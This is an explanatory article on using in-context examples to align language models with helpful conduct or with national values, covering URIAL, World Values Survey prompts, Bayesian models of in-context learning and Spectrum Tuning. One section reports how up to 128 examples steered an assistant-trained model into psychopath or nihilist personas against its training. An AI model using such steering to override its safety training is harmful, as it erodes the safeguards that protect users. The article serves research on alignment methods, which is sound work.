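# In-context demonstrations for aligning language models with chosen values and cultural perspectives

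## What it means to show a model examples

An in-context demonstration is an example question and answer placed in a language model's prompt before the real question. The model's answer then tends to resemble the examples in form, tone or point of view, even though the model has had no further training. Researchers first used demonstrations for tasks such as translation and trivia. From 2021 they also used them to make models behave like helpful assistants, and from 2024 to make models answer questions about values the way people in a particular country do.

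### Continuing a text

A language model takes some text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, the software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it reaches a stopping point. The numbers inside the model that determine the probabilities are called weights. Training adjusts the weights using an enormous body of text until the predictions are good.

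A prompt is the text a user gives a model, and everything the model generates is conditioned on it (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, and Llama 2, the Meta model used in several of the experiments on demonstrations, had one of 4,096. Windows are now much larger, so a handful of examples takes up very little of one.

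A model with only this training is called a base model. It tends to continue a text in a likely way, and the likely continuation of a question is often not an answer.

### One request, with and without examples

In January 2022, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, gave reporters a simple example. If someone asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model might well respond with similar requests, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old (Kahn, 2022, *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*). Leike said the model continues the prompt as if it were text on some random web page (Axios, 2022, *An AI to follow instructions*). Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, likewise points to the training data, where web pages often list a question beside related questions and answer none of them.

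Besides producing extra questions, base models can repeat the original question, add background to it, or answer it incoherently or unhelpfully, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) found in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. The model may still have the needed information. When Lin and colleagues gave the base version of Llama 2 a question about dogs, followed by the opening words "Thank you for asking! The", it continued fluently to the right answer, a Chihuahua.

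Demonstrations serve the same purpose as that opening phrase, but more thoroughly. Suppose the prompt begins with a request to explain rain to a six-year-old, followed by the word "Answer" and two short sentences about clouds. Next comes a request to explain why people sleep, also with two short sentences of answer. The request about the moon landing comes last, followed only by the word "Answer". A base model is now likely to continue with a couple of short sentences about astronauts rather than a list of further requests, because the text so far has answered each request before moving to the next. It may well then write a fourth request, since that fits the pattern too. Han's experiment guarded against this by cutting the output off as soon as the model generated the label that introduces a new question.

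How much a few examples help depends a good deal on how they are written. Lin and colleagues tested the smallest Llama 2 base model on 1,000 instructions and had OpenAI's models grade the responses from 1 to 5 on six aspects, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The model averaged 2.90 when given only the instruction in a simple template. Adding a few plain examples raised the average only to 3.18 and cut the average response from 162 words to 87, presumably because the answers in the examples were brief. The model scored much higher with examples that the researchers had rewritten in a fuller, friendlier style.

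### Zero-shot, few-shot and fixed weights

A prompt with an instruction and no examples is zero-shot. With one example it is one-shot, and with several it is few-shot. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gave the terms this sense. Its few-shot prompts included as many examples as the model's context window would hold, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Across the paper's benchmarks, larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones. Alignment experiments generally use fewer examples, from three to fourteen in the best-known cases, partly because an example answer to an open question is much longer than a quiz answer.

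In symbols, the model's output follows the distribution

p(answer | question, examples; θ)

where θ stands for the weights. The bar means "given". Because the model works token by token, this probability is a product: the probability of the answer's first token given the examples and the question, times the probability of its second token given all of that plus the first token, and so on to the end. A zero-shot prompt simply leaves the examples out. In every case θ stays the same. The examples act only as part of the text on which the model conditions, and when the next user sends a prompt without them, their effect is gone.

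Researchers call this adjustment in-context learning, but they have not settled how much learning takes place. Brown and colleagues meant the term to cover both learning a new task from the prompt and recognising a pattern from training. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats it as a form of pattern completion. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several attempts to explain it, some as Bayesian inference and others as something like the gradient descent used in training.

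If examples mainly bring out patterns already in the weights, then five answers from Romanian respondents can help align a model with Romanian values only to the extent that the training text has linked those views with others that Romanians hold. Choenni and Shutova (2024), who used examples to fit models to national values in *Self-Alignment*, write that their method can work only if the model already encodes associations between cultural values.

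### Fine-tuning and the instruction-tuned model

Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues training the model on a chosen dataset. This changes the weights from θ to θ′, so the model responds differently even to a question with no examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues say the dataset usually has thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

The same text can have quite different effects when it is used as a prompt and when it is used for fine-tuning. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the numbers from 1 to 63. When the list is in the prompt, the model assigns a very high probability to 64 as the next item. A model fine-tuned on the list does not give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, though it picks up the counting pattern if the sequence continues. Fine-tuning makes texts of that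 kind more probable in general, while the prompt places the model at a particular point in such a text.

An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions, starting with training on pairs of instructions and good responses. As a course at Aalto University explains, the model still predicts the next token, but the training has made some continuations more likely and others less likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. People rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and a second model is trained to predict their rankings. The developers then train the original model to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

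OpenAI applied both stages to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. When asked about the moon landing, it began, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that human evaluators preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI thought of the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit through prompts alone. The chat assistants in general use today are instruction-tuned, so they don't need examples to show that a question calls for an answer, but examples can still change what kind of answer they give.

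### Two senses of "alignment"

Researchers writing about demonstrations use the word "alignment" for two different aims. One is general good conduct. Askell and colleagues call a system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, meaning that it attempts the task, gives accurate information with suitable uncertainty, and declines to assist in dangerous acts. A model can meet this standard more or less closely, and people from many places would agree on a large share of the judgments, though Askell and colleagues grant that what counts as harmful varies across people and cultures.

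The other aim is to match the values of a chosen person or population. Suppose a model must complete a statement about how important religion is in one's life with "important" or "unimportant". Helpfulness and harmlessness do not determine the answer, but a researcher who wants the model to reflect Indonesia or Germany can look up what most people there say. A model may therefore be well aligned with one country and badly aligned with another. Matching a country's majority view does not mean approving of it, since the researcher, or many of that country's own citizens, may consider that view harmful.

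Training a model to follow instructions does not ensure that it reflects the values of a chosen culture. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that InstructGPT, which was trained to follow instructions in English, leaned towards the cultural values of English speakers. In 2024, Choenni and Shutova tested five models already tuned for instructions or chat. They found that the models matched American answers relatively well in English but did worse in most other combinations of language and country.

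### The World Values Survey

Measuring how well a model fits a country requires a record of what its people think, most commonly the World Values Survey (WVS). The political scientist Ronald Inglehart and colleagues started the survey in 1981, and national teams repeat it about every five years. They interview a representative sample of adults living in private households, whatever their citizenship, mostly face to face. The target is the equivalent of 1,200 respondents in most countries, 1,000 in small ones and at least 1,500 in very large or diverse ones. The seventh wave, which recent model studies use, covered 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to the record for the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* at GESIS, a German social science archive. Papers that used early releases give lower figures, such as the 57 countries in Choenni and Shutova.

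The World Values Survey's questions cover family, religion, trust, happiness, migration, corruption, politics and the ethics of private conduct. For example, respondents say how important religion is to them, or how far they agree that children suffer when a woman works for pay. The survey suits work on language models because the data are free, the questions are comparable across countries, and most have a fixed set of answers, so a researcher can turn a question and a country's most common answer into a demonstration or a test item. It is also established outside computer science, with users that include governments, the World Bank and thousands of social scientists.

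The American interviews in the seventh wave took place in April and May 2017, so a model that matches "American values" on this measure matches what Americans said that spring and may not match what they would say now. An eighth wave began in 2024 and is planned to run through 2026, according to *WVS World Values Survey*, a project page from the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies.

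### From sample conversations to survey answers

In 2021, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic moved from using examples to demonstrate tasks to using them to demonstrate conduct. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. The group placed this text, about 4,600 words that they had not tried to optimise, before each request. Models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour, even though none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, and larger models did so more reliably. On programming tests, the prompt seemed to worsen the results of small models and improve those of the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion weights. Askell and colleagues still regarded the prompt as a baseline. They worried that prompting might produce only an imitation of an assistant that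 seemed honest but implied, for example, that it could book a flight.

InstructGPT followed within weeks. OpenAI made it the default for its customers, and fine-tuning became the usual way to build an assistant. In 2023 Han wrote that the alternative of giving a base model only examples was surprisingly underexplored. Han retrieved about nine relevant examples for each new question and used GPT-4 to compare the answers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with those of an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 preferred Llama 2's answers 78.4% of the time when it was given the examples and 11.4% of the time when it wasn't. Later that year Lin and colleagues got assistant-like behaviour from base models with three fixed examples and a short written instruction, a method they named URIAL. All these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

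Choenni and Shutova applied the technique to cultural values in 2024 and believed they were the first to do so. Han and Lin had used examples in place of assistant training, but Choenni and Shutova started with models that had already been trained as assistants. Their examples were World Values Survey questions, each paired with the majority answer from the country whose outlook they wanted the model to reflect.

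## Deciding what the examples are for: a better answer or a particular perspective

A prompt that makes a model helpful looks much like a prompt that makes it answer as a Romanian would. Both are lists of questions with answers, but the answers serve different purposes. Choenni and Shutova made this distinction when they compared their work with SELF-ALIGN, an earlier method whose examples were high-quality responses for a model to mimic. They called that the traditional use of examples, and used their own examples to elicit another perspective from the model.

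One prompt contained five statements about immigration, each completed with the answer most Americans gave in the World Values Survey. The imagined speaker agreed that immigration increases employment, strengthens cultural diversity and fills important job vacancies, and disagreed that it increases the crime rate or leads to social conflict. Llama 3 then completed the next statement by disagreeing that immigration increases the risk of terrorism. This matched the American majority, which its answers had not reliably done without the examples.

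Those five lines belong in the prompt because most Americans gave those answers, not because they are models of good writing. A quality demonstration shows what a good answer looks like, while a perspective demonstration shows how a given person, group or country answers. The purpose also determines how much a prompt writer may edit. The restyling that helped Lin and colleagues would do harm here, because making the immigration answers more nuanced would make them a less accurate record of what Americans said.

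### Bringing out a skill and overriding a default

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, divide the uses of examples differently. They use the term capability elicitation for cases where examples get a base model to do a task it already has the skill for and that has a correct answer, such as translating a sentence or labeling a review as positive or negative. In-context steerability is a model's ability to use new information in the prompt to override its default tendencies and match a new source of answers. They illustrate this with a user who wants an email in their own style. The model can't predict that style in advance, so it has to allow for many styles and use the examples to narrow them down.

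The two distinctions often group demonstrations the same way. Showing a model how to label reviews is both a quality demonstration and capability elicitation. Showing it how one survey respondent answered ten questions, so that it can predict the answer to an eleventh, is a perspective demonstration and requires steerability.

The two distinctions don't always match because Choenni and Shutova classify examples by what they show, while Sorensen and colleagues classify them by what the model has to do with them. The email in a user's own style shows a way of writing and expresses no outlook, yet it requires steerability, as does estimating an unknown distribution from numbers drawn from it. Conversely, a perspective demonstration can rely heavily on knowledge the model already has. "What do most Romanians say about religion?" has a factual answer, so Romanian examples draw on latent knowledge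 and also override a default.

### Testing a set of examples

Reversing every answer in a set of examples is a quick way to find out what the set is for. If the reversed immigration set describes a different respondent whom a researcher might equally want to represent, the examples are perspective demonstrations. Reversing a set of helpful replies produces unhelpful or false ones, which are useful only as examples of what to avoid.

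It also helps to ask whether a question has one right answer for everyone, like the capital of Australia, or depends on who is answering, like the importance of religion in one's life. Some survey questions fall in between. Whether immigration increases the crime rate is partly an empirical matter, but an example built from a survey records what people said, whether or not they were correct. If a prompt mixes such examples with ordinary factual questions, it can be unclear whether the model should report the evidence or the opinion.

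Neither of these tests shows how far the examples have to shift the model's answers. The simplest way to check is to run the questions without examples and see which answers the model already tends to give. If it already gives the target answers, a high score with examples is weak evidence of steering. A handful of examples may be too few if the model almost never gives those answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, adds a useful control, which is that steering should leave answers largely unchanged on questions where the groups hardly differ. If a prompt meant to convey Romanian views also shifts those answers, the model has probably picked up something else.

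### Examples as evidence about the author

Treating the model as a mixture of possible authors makes it easiest to see why the starting lean matters so much. The training text comes from many people, and predicting the next word of a document is easier with an estimate of what kind of document it is and who might have written it. On this account, the examples in a prompt are evidence about the author, and each one shifts weight towards the authors who would have been likely to write it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave the idea its standard form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, where a hidden "concept" shared by all the examples takes the place of the author. They also trained models on a small artificial dataset and saw in-context learning emerge.

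Suppose there are only two possible authors, A and B, where A stands for the model's usual outlook and B for the one the examples are supposed to bring out. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of B after n examples = odds of B before × rⁿ

where r is the probability that B would give an example's answer, divided by the probability that A would. If 80% of people with outlook B give a certain answer and 20% of people with outlook A do, r is 4. Starting from a weight of 10%, the odds of B are 1 to 9. Three examples multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which gives 64 to 9, or about 88%. Starting from 0.1%, the odds are 1 to 999, and even five examples, which multiply them by 1,024, leave B at about 51%.

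| Number of examples | Weight on B, starting at 10% | Weight on B, starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 31% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 64% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 88% | 6% |
| 4 | 97% | 20% |
| 5 | 99% | 51% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% |

In the right-hand column, the weight barely changes over the first three examples and then rises quickly, so a failed attempt with three examples doesn't prove that a model can't take a perspective.

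The model's prediction is an average over both authors, so the chance of getting B's typical answer is not the same as the weight on B. Suppose 80% of B's group and 20% of A's group would give a certain answer. With 88% of the weight on B, the chance of that answer is 0.88 × 80% + 0.12 × 20%, or about 73%. It can never exceed 80%, however many examples the prompt contains.

The choice of examples matters as much as their number. An answer that both groups give equally often has an r of 1 and changes nothing, so a prompt full of statements such as "family is important" might give very little evidence of which country's perspective is intended. If 60% of B's group and 50% of A's group give each answer, r is 1.2, and it takes 13 examples to bring B from 10% to above one half. Demonstrations of answer quality for a base model probably have a very high r, because a web page that only lists questions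 would almost never contain a full, polite answer after each one. A few examples are therefore enough to rule that kind of page out.

PICLe, a method for choosing persona examples, builds on the same account.

### Where real models depart from the arithmetic

The calculation assumes that the model starts with some weight on B, only two authors are possible, every example counts equally and independently, and the model combines the examples exactly according to Bayes' rule. None of these assumptions is quite true of a real model, but the overall shape of the curve holds up well.

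*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test for questions of outlook. The researchers gave an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights up to 128 examples of a persona answering yes or no to whether it would say a given statement. The personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist, all of which assistant training makes unlikely. As the examples accumulated, the share of answers in character stayed low at first, then rose steeply and levelled off. An equation with the same structure as the one above, which adds evidence to starting odds on a logarithmic scale, predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98. That figure also covers runs in which the researchers directly altered the model's internal activity, and they fitted the equation to averages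 rather than single answers.

Their equation differs in that the evidence grows with N raised to a power below 1, where N is the number of examples, so each new example adds less than the one before. If the evidence grew with the square root of N, a power chosen here for simple arithmetic, bringing B from 0.1% to 51% would take 25 examples instead of five.

The order of examples matters too. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed open models sequences of flips from a biased coin, where the correct prediction is known exactly. The models started out expecting too many heads but updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Three flips improved the predictions a great deal, but even 100 didn't make them fully accurate. Bayes' rule matched the models' predictions better when older flips were given less weight. At the rates they estimated, the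 oldest of five flips would have about 60% of the weight of the newest in the base version of Llama 3.1, but only about 5% in the instruction-tuned version. It is unclear whether survey answers would lose weight as quickly, since each one concerns a different question.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) concluded in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that it is not. If a Bayesian forecaster invents further data, the forecast should not change on average, because invented data contain no new information. They tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data and found that the models violated this condition in some settings, mainly when the invented sequences were long. This is a strong objection to treating a model's probabilities as principled estimates of uncertainty, but a much weaker one to the rough claim that strong defaults need more evidence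 to override.

Better models may come closer to Bayesian updating, though the evidence is mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable base models update more consistently, whereas Gupta and colleagues saw no benefit from size in their coin flips. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models state probabilities while guessing an animal from yes-or-no questions or identifying a fictional protein from experiments. Every model they tried strayed far from Bayes' rule after a few pieces of evidence when it answered without reasoning, but the newer models computed the simpler protein probabilities almost exactly when they wrote out their reasoning first. Those models were deliberately calculating with stated probabilities, so a reasoning model won't necessarily take up the outlook implied by five survey answers.

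The assumption that the examples have only two possible authors is the easiest one to forget when choosing them. Another possible author is a person who agrees with everything, and five "agree" answers in a row are strong evidence for that person. Choenni and Shutova occasionally got explanations from Llama 3 that amounted to "agree if the previous statements were agreed with". Bigelow and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of statements that called for a yes and for a no.

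### What instruction tuning does to steerability

If examples have to overcome a model's initial leaning, training that strengthens that leaning should make them less effective. To test this on a large scale, Sorensen and colleagues assembled Spectrum Suite, which contains more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Almost none of the tasks has a single correct answer. Many use answers from one identifiable person at a time, including survey opinions, film ratings, judgments of hate speech and preferences between chatbot replies. Others use haiku, baby names or random draws from a deck of cards. Each task has a short description followed by a series of examples, and the model has to predict each answer from the ones before it.

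They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models: Gemma 3 (12 billion weights), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). To make the comparison fair, they tried three prompt formats on each instruction-tuned version and kept the best result. Across 76 comparisons on tasks with a fixed set of answers, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35, made no significant difference in 33 and raised it in 7. (The published counts add up to 75.) Two of the seven gains were on predicting people's preferences between chatbot replies, which is close to what instruction tuning trains for.

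The same procedure gave very different results on eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Instruction tuning raised few-shot accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons, left it unchanged in 13 and lowered it in 2. This contrast is the main evidence that capability elicitation and in-context steerability are separate abilities. A model can score well on factual questions when given examples and still be poor at following examples of somebody's opinions.

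How much instruction tuning hurts prediction depends on the measure. Given up to 21 of a respondent's earlier answers to World Values Survey questions, the base version of Gemma predicted the next answer correctly 42.1% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version was only slightly worse at 40.4%. But the loss, a score that penalises a model for giving a low probability to the answer the person actually chose, rose from 1.50 to 4.10 because the instruction-tuned model was far too confident when it was wrong. The instruction-tuned model is therefore nearly as useful for predicting the single most likely answer, but much less useful for estimating how uncertain that prediction is.

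Sorensen and colleagues offer three possible explanations and leave testing them to others. Instruction tuning may create defaults so strong that examples can't easily override them. Developers may train models too heavily on tasks with one right answer. Or the models may fit particular benchmarks too closely.

Their remedy, also called Spectrum Tuning, fine-tunes a base model on tasks of the same kind. Each training text contains a description and many answers in random order, and the model learns only from predicting the answers. When it predicts the first answer, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over all the answers that fit. It does best on later answers by adjusting to the examples so far. On tasks from data sources not used in training, the resulting models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied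 in the other. Accuracy changed less, staying the same in ten comparisons, improving in three and falling in two. So the method mostly preserves the base model's ability to follow examples and makes its probabilities more reliable.

Spectrum Tuning also helped when the prompt had a description and no examples. In 21 comparisons, the tuned model's spread of answers was closer than the base model's to the target, usually a spread of human responses, in 10, equally close in 10 and further away in one. The instruction-tuned models did worse than the base models on every dataset.

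In an additional experiment, training on ordinary capability tasks in the same format, with the same amount of data, gave almost the same steerability as training on Spectrum Suite, but improved variety and distribution matching much less. This weakens the case that single-answer tasks alone cause the loss of steerability. When the researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to instruction-tuned models instead of base models, it reversed most of the worsening in multiple-choice loss, which suggests that the ability was still there but hard to reach.

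All these models had 8 to 14 billion weights. The Spectrum-tuned versions do worse than ordinary assistants on general tests and at following precise requests. They also have no safety guardrails, so they try to follow whatever description and examples they receive.

A year later, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied how steerability fades during training. They steered models with written instructions rather than examples, using everyday dilemmas with two options, one favouring, say, personal choice and the other the group. GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 were all easy to steer to either side at the start. They then trained copies of each model to favour one side. The copies soon gave that side's answer by default, and with more training they gave it even when told to answer from the other side.

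A model might fail in this way because its training makes it refuse the instruction, or because it can no longer tell which answer the other side would give. Refusal accounted for only a small share of the failures. The models mostly also failed when asked only to identify the answer that matched a described view. Training the Llama copies on that identification task alone raised both identification and steering from near zero to above 90%, while the models largely kept their new default. Some of the recovery may be transfer between the two tasks, since their prompts had similar wording.

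In the Bayesian account, a strong default is a low starting weight on B, which more examples can overcome. If a model can't distinguish B's answers from A's, r is close to 1 and more examples hardly help. Experiments by Dierking and colleagues point towards the second problem, but they used models trained on deliberately one-sided data. Commercial assistants combine many training goals, and how much of each problem they have is unknown.

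### Hard cases

An example might show a user asking for a joke about a religion and the assistant politely declining. The politeness reflects quality, since few people would prefer a rude refusal, but the decision to decline is a moral stance, and plenty of people would want the joke. To test whether the example conveys a perspective, it is better to keep the tone and change only the decision, because reversing the whole example changes both at once. If some group would find a polite joke equally acceptable, the example conveys a perspective as well as a style. Hardly anyone would accept an answer that helped a user make a bomb, so refusing that request can count as quality alone.

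The model isn't told which trait an example is meant to show. Each polite refusal in the prompt makes the model more likely to infer an author who is both courteous and cautious. Adding a polite, willing answer to a different sensitive request would help separate courtesy from caution. Leaving out refusals doesn't keep moral stance out of the prompt, as Askell and colleagues found with their sample conversations.

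Examples of customary politeness are hard to classify for a different reason. A formal Japanese letter traditionally opens with a remark about the season, which an English-speaking reader may find roundabout, while a Japanese reader may find a letter without it abrupt. Both forms are legitimate, so the example looks like a perspective demonstration, but one form is plainly better once the writer knows who will read the letter. If the aim is a letter that suits its reader, it makes sense to treat the example as a quality demonstration and have a Japanese reader judge it. The model still needs to be steerable if its default is to come straight to the point.

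Following Japanese letter-writing conventions is no evidence that a model's values match. A model could write a flawless seasonal greeting and still answer questions about family or religion as an American would. But because a Japanese author is more likely to write such a greeting, example letters that include one might also shift the model's opinions toward Japanese views, even if nobody asked for that. Asking the model a few value questions with and without the letters would show whether they have this effect.

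A "neutral" answer to a contested question is the hardest of these cases. An example that answers "Should euthanasia be legal?" with the main arguments on each side seems to show good conduct. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the general approach Overton pluralism, where a model presents all the reasonable perspectives on a subject. It distinguishes this from steerable pluralism, where the model takes a particular perspective suited to the context, and distributional pluralism, where the model's answers roughly match the spread of opinion in a population.

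Someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and Dierking and colleagues note that a model's default perspective can show in such choices of framing. Some people would also say that certain questions, such as whether homosexuality is ever justifiable, don't deserve balanced treatment, and they would disagree about which side to favor. A neutral example is therefore a quality demonstration only for people who already accept its list of reasonable views.

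An even-handed summary also represents a population poorly. If 60% of a country's respondents support legal euthanasia and 40% oppose it, such a summary matches neither the majority's answer nor the 60–40 split, and hardly any respondent would have given it. An author who wants the model to answer as that country's people do should leave such examples out, even if they are the best written.

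## Writing examples that show what a good answer looks like

When the aim is a good answer rather than a particular outlook, the prompt writer can edit the examples, and this editing matters at least as much as the choice of questions. The best-known case is URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment"), a prompt for base models by Lin and colleagues.

### What the URIAL prompt contains

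The prompt opens with a short instruction, or system prompt, which Lin and colleagues adapted from the one for Llama 2's chat model. The instruction introduces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant and explains the headings that mark queries and answers. It describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, calls for detailed, well-structured answers in an engaging tone, and allows the assistant to decline controversial topics. Three examples follow, bringing the total to 1,011 tokens, or 671 words.

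In one URIAL example, the user asks for common types of renewable energy. The answer opens with a greeting, restates the question as a statement, and gives five numbered items, each with a topic, a colon and some detail. It ends with a short summary and an invitation to ask more. A plainer answer, like those in many instruction datasets, might just be "Solar energy, wind energy" and so on. Another URIAL example, about how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, has the same structure, with six techniques and a final warning that coercion is illegal. The format is based on ChatGPT's answers, which are often lists.

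In the remaining example, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole their money. The answer expresses sympathy and declines in one sentence. It then suggests talking to someone trusted and reporting any crime to the authorities, and warns that violence can have serious consequences for both people. Lin and colleagues deliberately avoided a bare "Sorry, I cannot answer this", so the example shows how to refuse while still offering the user some help.

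### Where a chat model and its base model differ

This emphasis on style came from an analysis of what fine-tuning changes. Lin and colleagues recorded the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's answers to questions, always taking the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

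One question was who created Superman. After the words "two American comic book", the chat model's most likely next word was "artists", with a probability of 48%, just ahead of "writers". The base model's most likely next word was "writers", at 58%, and "artists" was third, at 13%, though either word leads to a correct answer.

Across 1,000 questions, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly words of style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", "sorry" and "cannot", while words that carried facts seldom changed. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The differences were largest at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice was on average among the base model's top five, which helps explain why a friendly opening phrase was enough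 to get the right answer about the Chihuahua.

### Is alignment superficial?

Lin and colleagues took these results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in its original training, and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use with users. Zhou and colleagues had proposed the hypothesis earlier in 2023, after fine-tuning a 65-billion-weight model on just 1,000 examples.

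The token analysis supports part of this. If the base model ranks the right facts highly once an answer is under way, it must already have had those facts. But the base model was continuing text that the chat model had written, so the chat model's earlier choices helped it. Without them, it might have gone wrong at the first word.

Some of the shifted words also affect more than style. "Cannot" near the start of a reply can determine whether the user gets instructions for a crime. A change at one position in a hundred may therefore change how the model behaves, which is what matters for alignment in the sense of being helpful and harmless.

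Work on mathematical reasoning shows how much a few tokens can matter. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In one experiment, a 32-billion-parameter base model wrote solutions to competition problems, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever the two models' predictions differed most. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens raised accuracy from about 8% to about 25%, the trained model's level. Replacing about 5% of the tokens in the trained model's solutions with base-model tokens lowered its accuracy to about 8%. Most of the substituted words looked reasonable to a reader.

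The same experiments also partly support the hypothesis, because the trained model's preferred token was usually already among the base model's top three. Training had mostly changed which of these likely tokens the model chose. How many tokens shift also depends on the kind of training. On mathematics, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions shifted far more tokens than reinforcement learning did, both in *Sparse but Critical* and in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), which used a ranking test like Lin and colleagues' on newer models. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that good enough training demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself.

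Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

A program here can contain a prompt, training data or extra weights, and its length is measured in bits. Under the hypothesis, a short program is enough for many hard tasks once the weights of a pre-trained model are available. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked, including URIAL-style prompts.

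They found that a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on a set of school mathematics problems. None of the three base models they tested had exceeded 29.6% unaided. Precise instruction following was harder, and the best scores required programs of slightly more than a megabyte. Prompts gave the best results only among the shortest programs, where gains were modest. Larger gains required training data or added weights. So "superficial" is a matter of degree and varies by task. They tested only mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the results don't show how much information it takes to change a model's values.

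### How URIAL scored

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on the same 1,000 instructions as the plain examples. GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary requests on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the safety of answers to 200 harmful ones. These are the results, out of 5, for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, where the average covers all six aspects:

| Model and prompt | Helpfulness | Factuality | Engagement | Safety | Average |
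|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 3.23 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Base model, retrieved examples | 3.98 | 4.00 | 4.02 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Chat model | 4.10 | 4.26 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 4.47 |

More than half of URIAL's lead over retrieved examples comes from safety, and much of the rest from engagement. The gains in helpfulness and factuality are small. Unlike the other two prompts, URIAL also includes an example of a refusal and a system prompt that forbids harmful content, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from restyling. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) is better designed to measure this, because it tests all eight combinations of including or omitting the formatting, the system prompt and the examples.

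With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than fine-tuning. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for its instruction-tuned version, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 4.74, against 4.67 for its chat version. When people compared 100 pairs of answers from the two Mistral models, they preferred URIAL's in 20.0% of cases and the instruction-tuned model's in 8.9%, and called the other 71.1% a tie, which suggests the two were about equally good. Later tests against instruction-tuned models were less favourable to URIAL, and its scores depend partly on decoding settings. Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and agent tasks might still need fine-tuning.

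### Fixed examples and retrieved ones

Unlike URIAL, which always uses the same examples, Han chose new ones for every question. Han started with 9,716 user requests from a public collection and paired each with an answer from GPT-3.5. For each test question, a retrieval model found the requests closest in meaning. Han added them to the prompt with their answers, skipping any over 500 tokens, up to a limit of about 3,000 tokens. The most relevant went last, next to the test question.

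To test whether relevance mattered, Han also drew examples at random from the same collection. Llama 2's win rate was 11.4% with no examples, 62.9% with random ones and 78.4% with retrieved ones. So about three-quarters of the improvement came from including any questions with good answers, and the rest came from their relevance.

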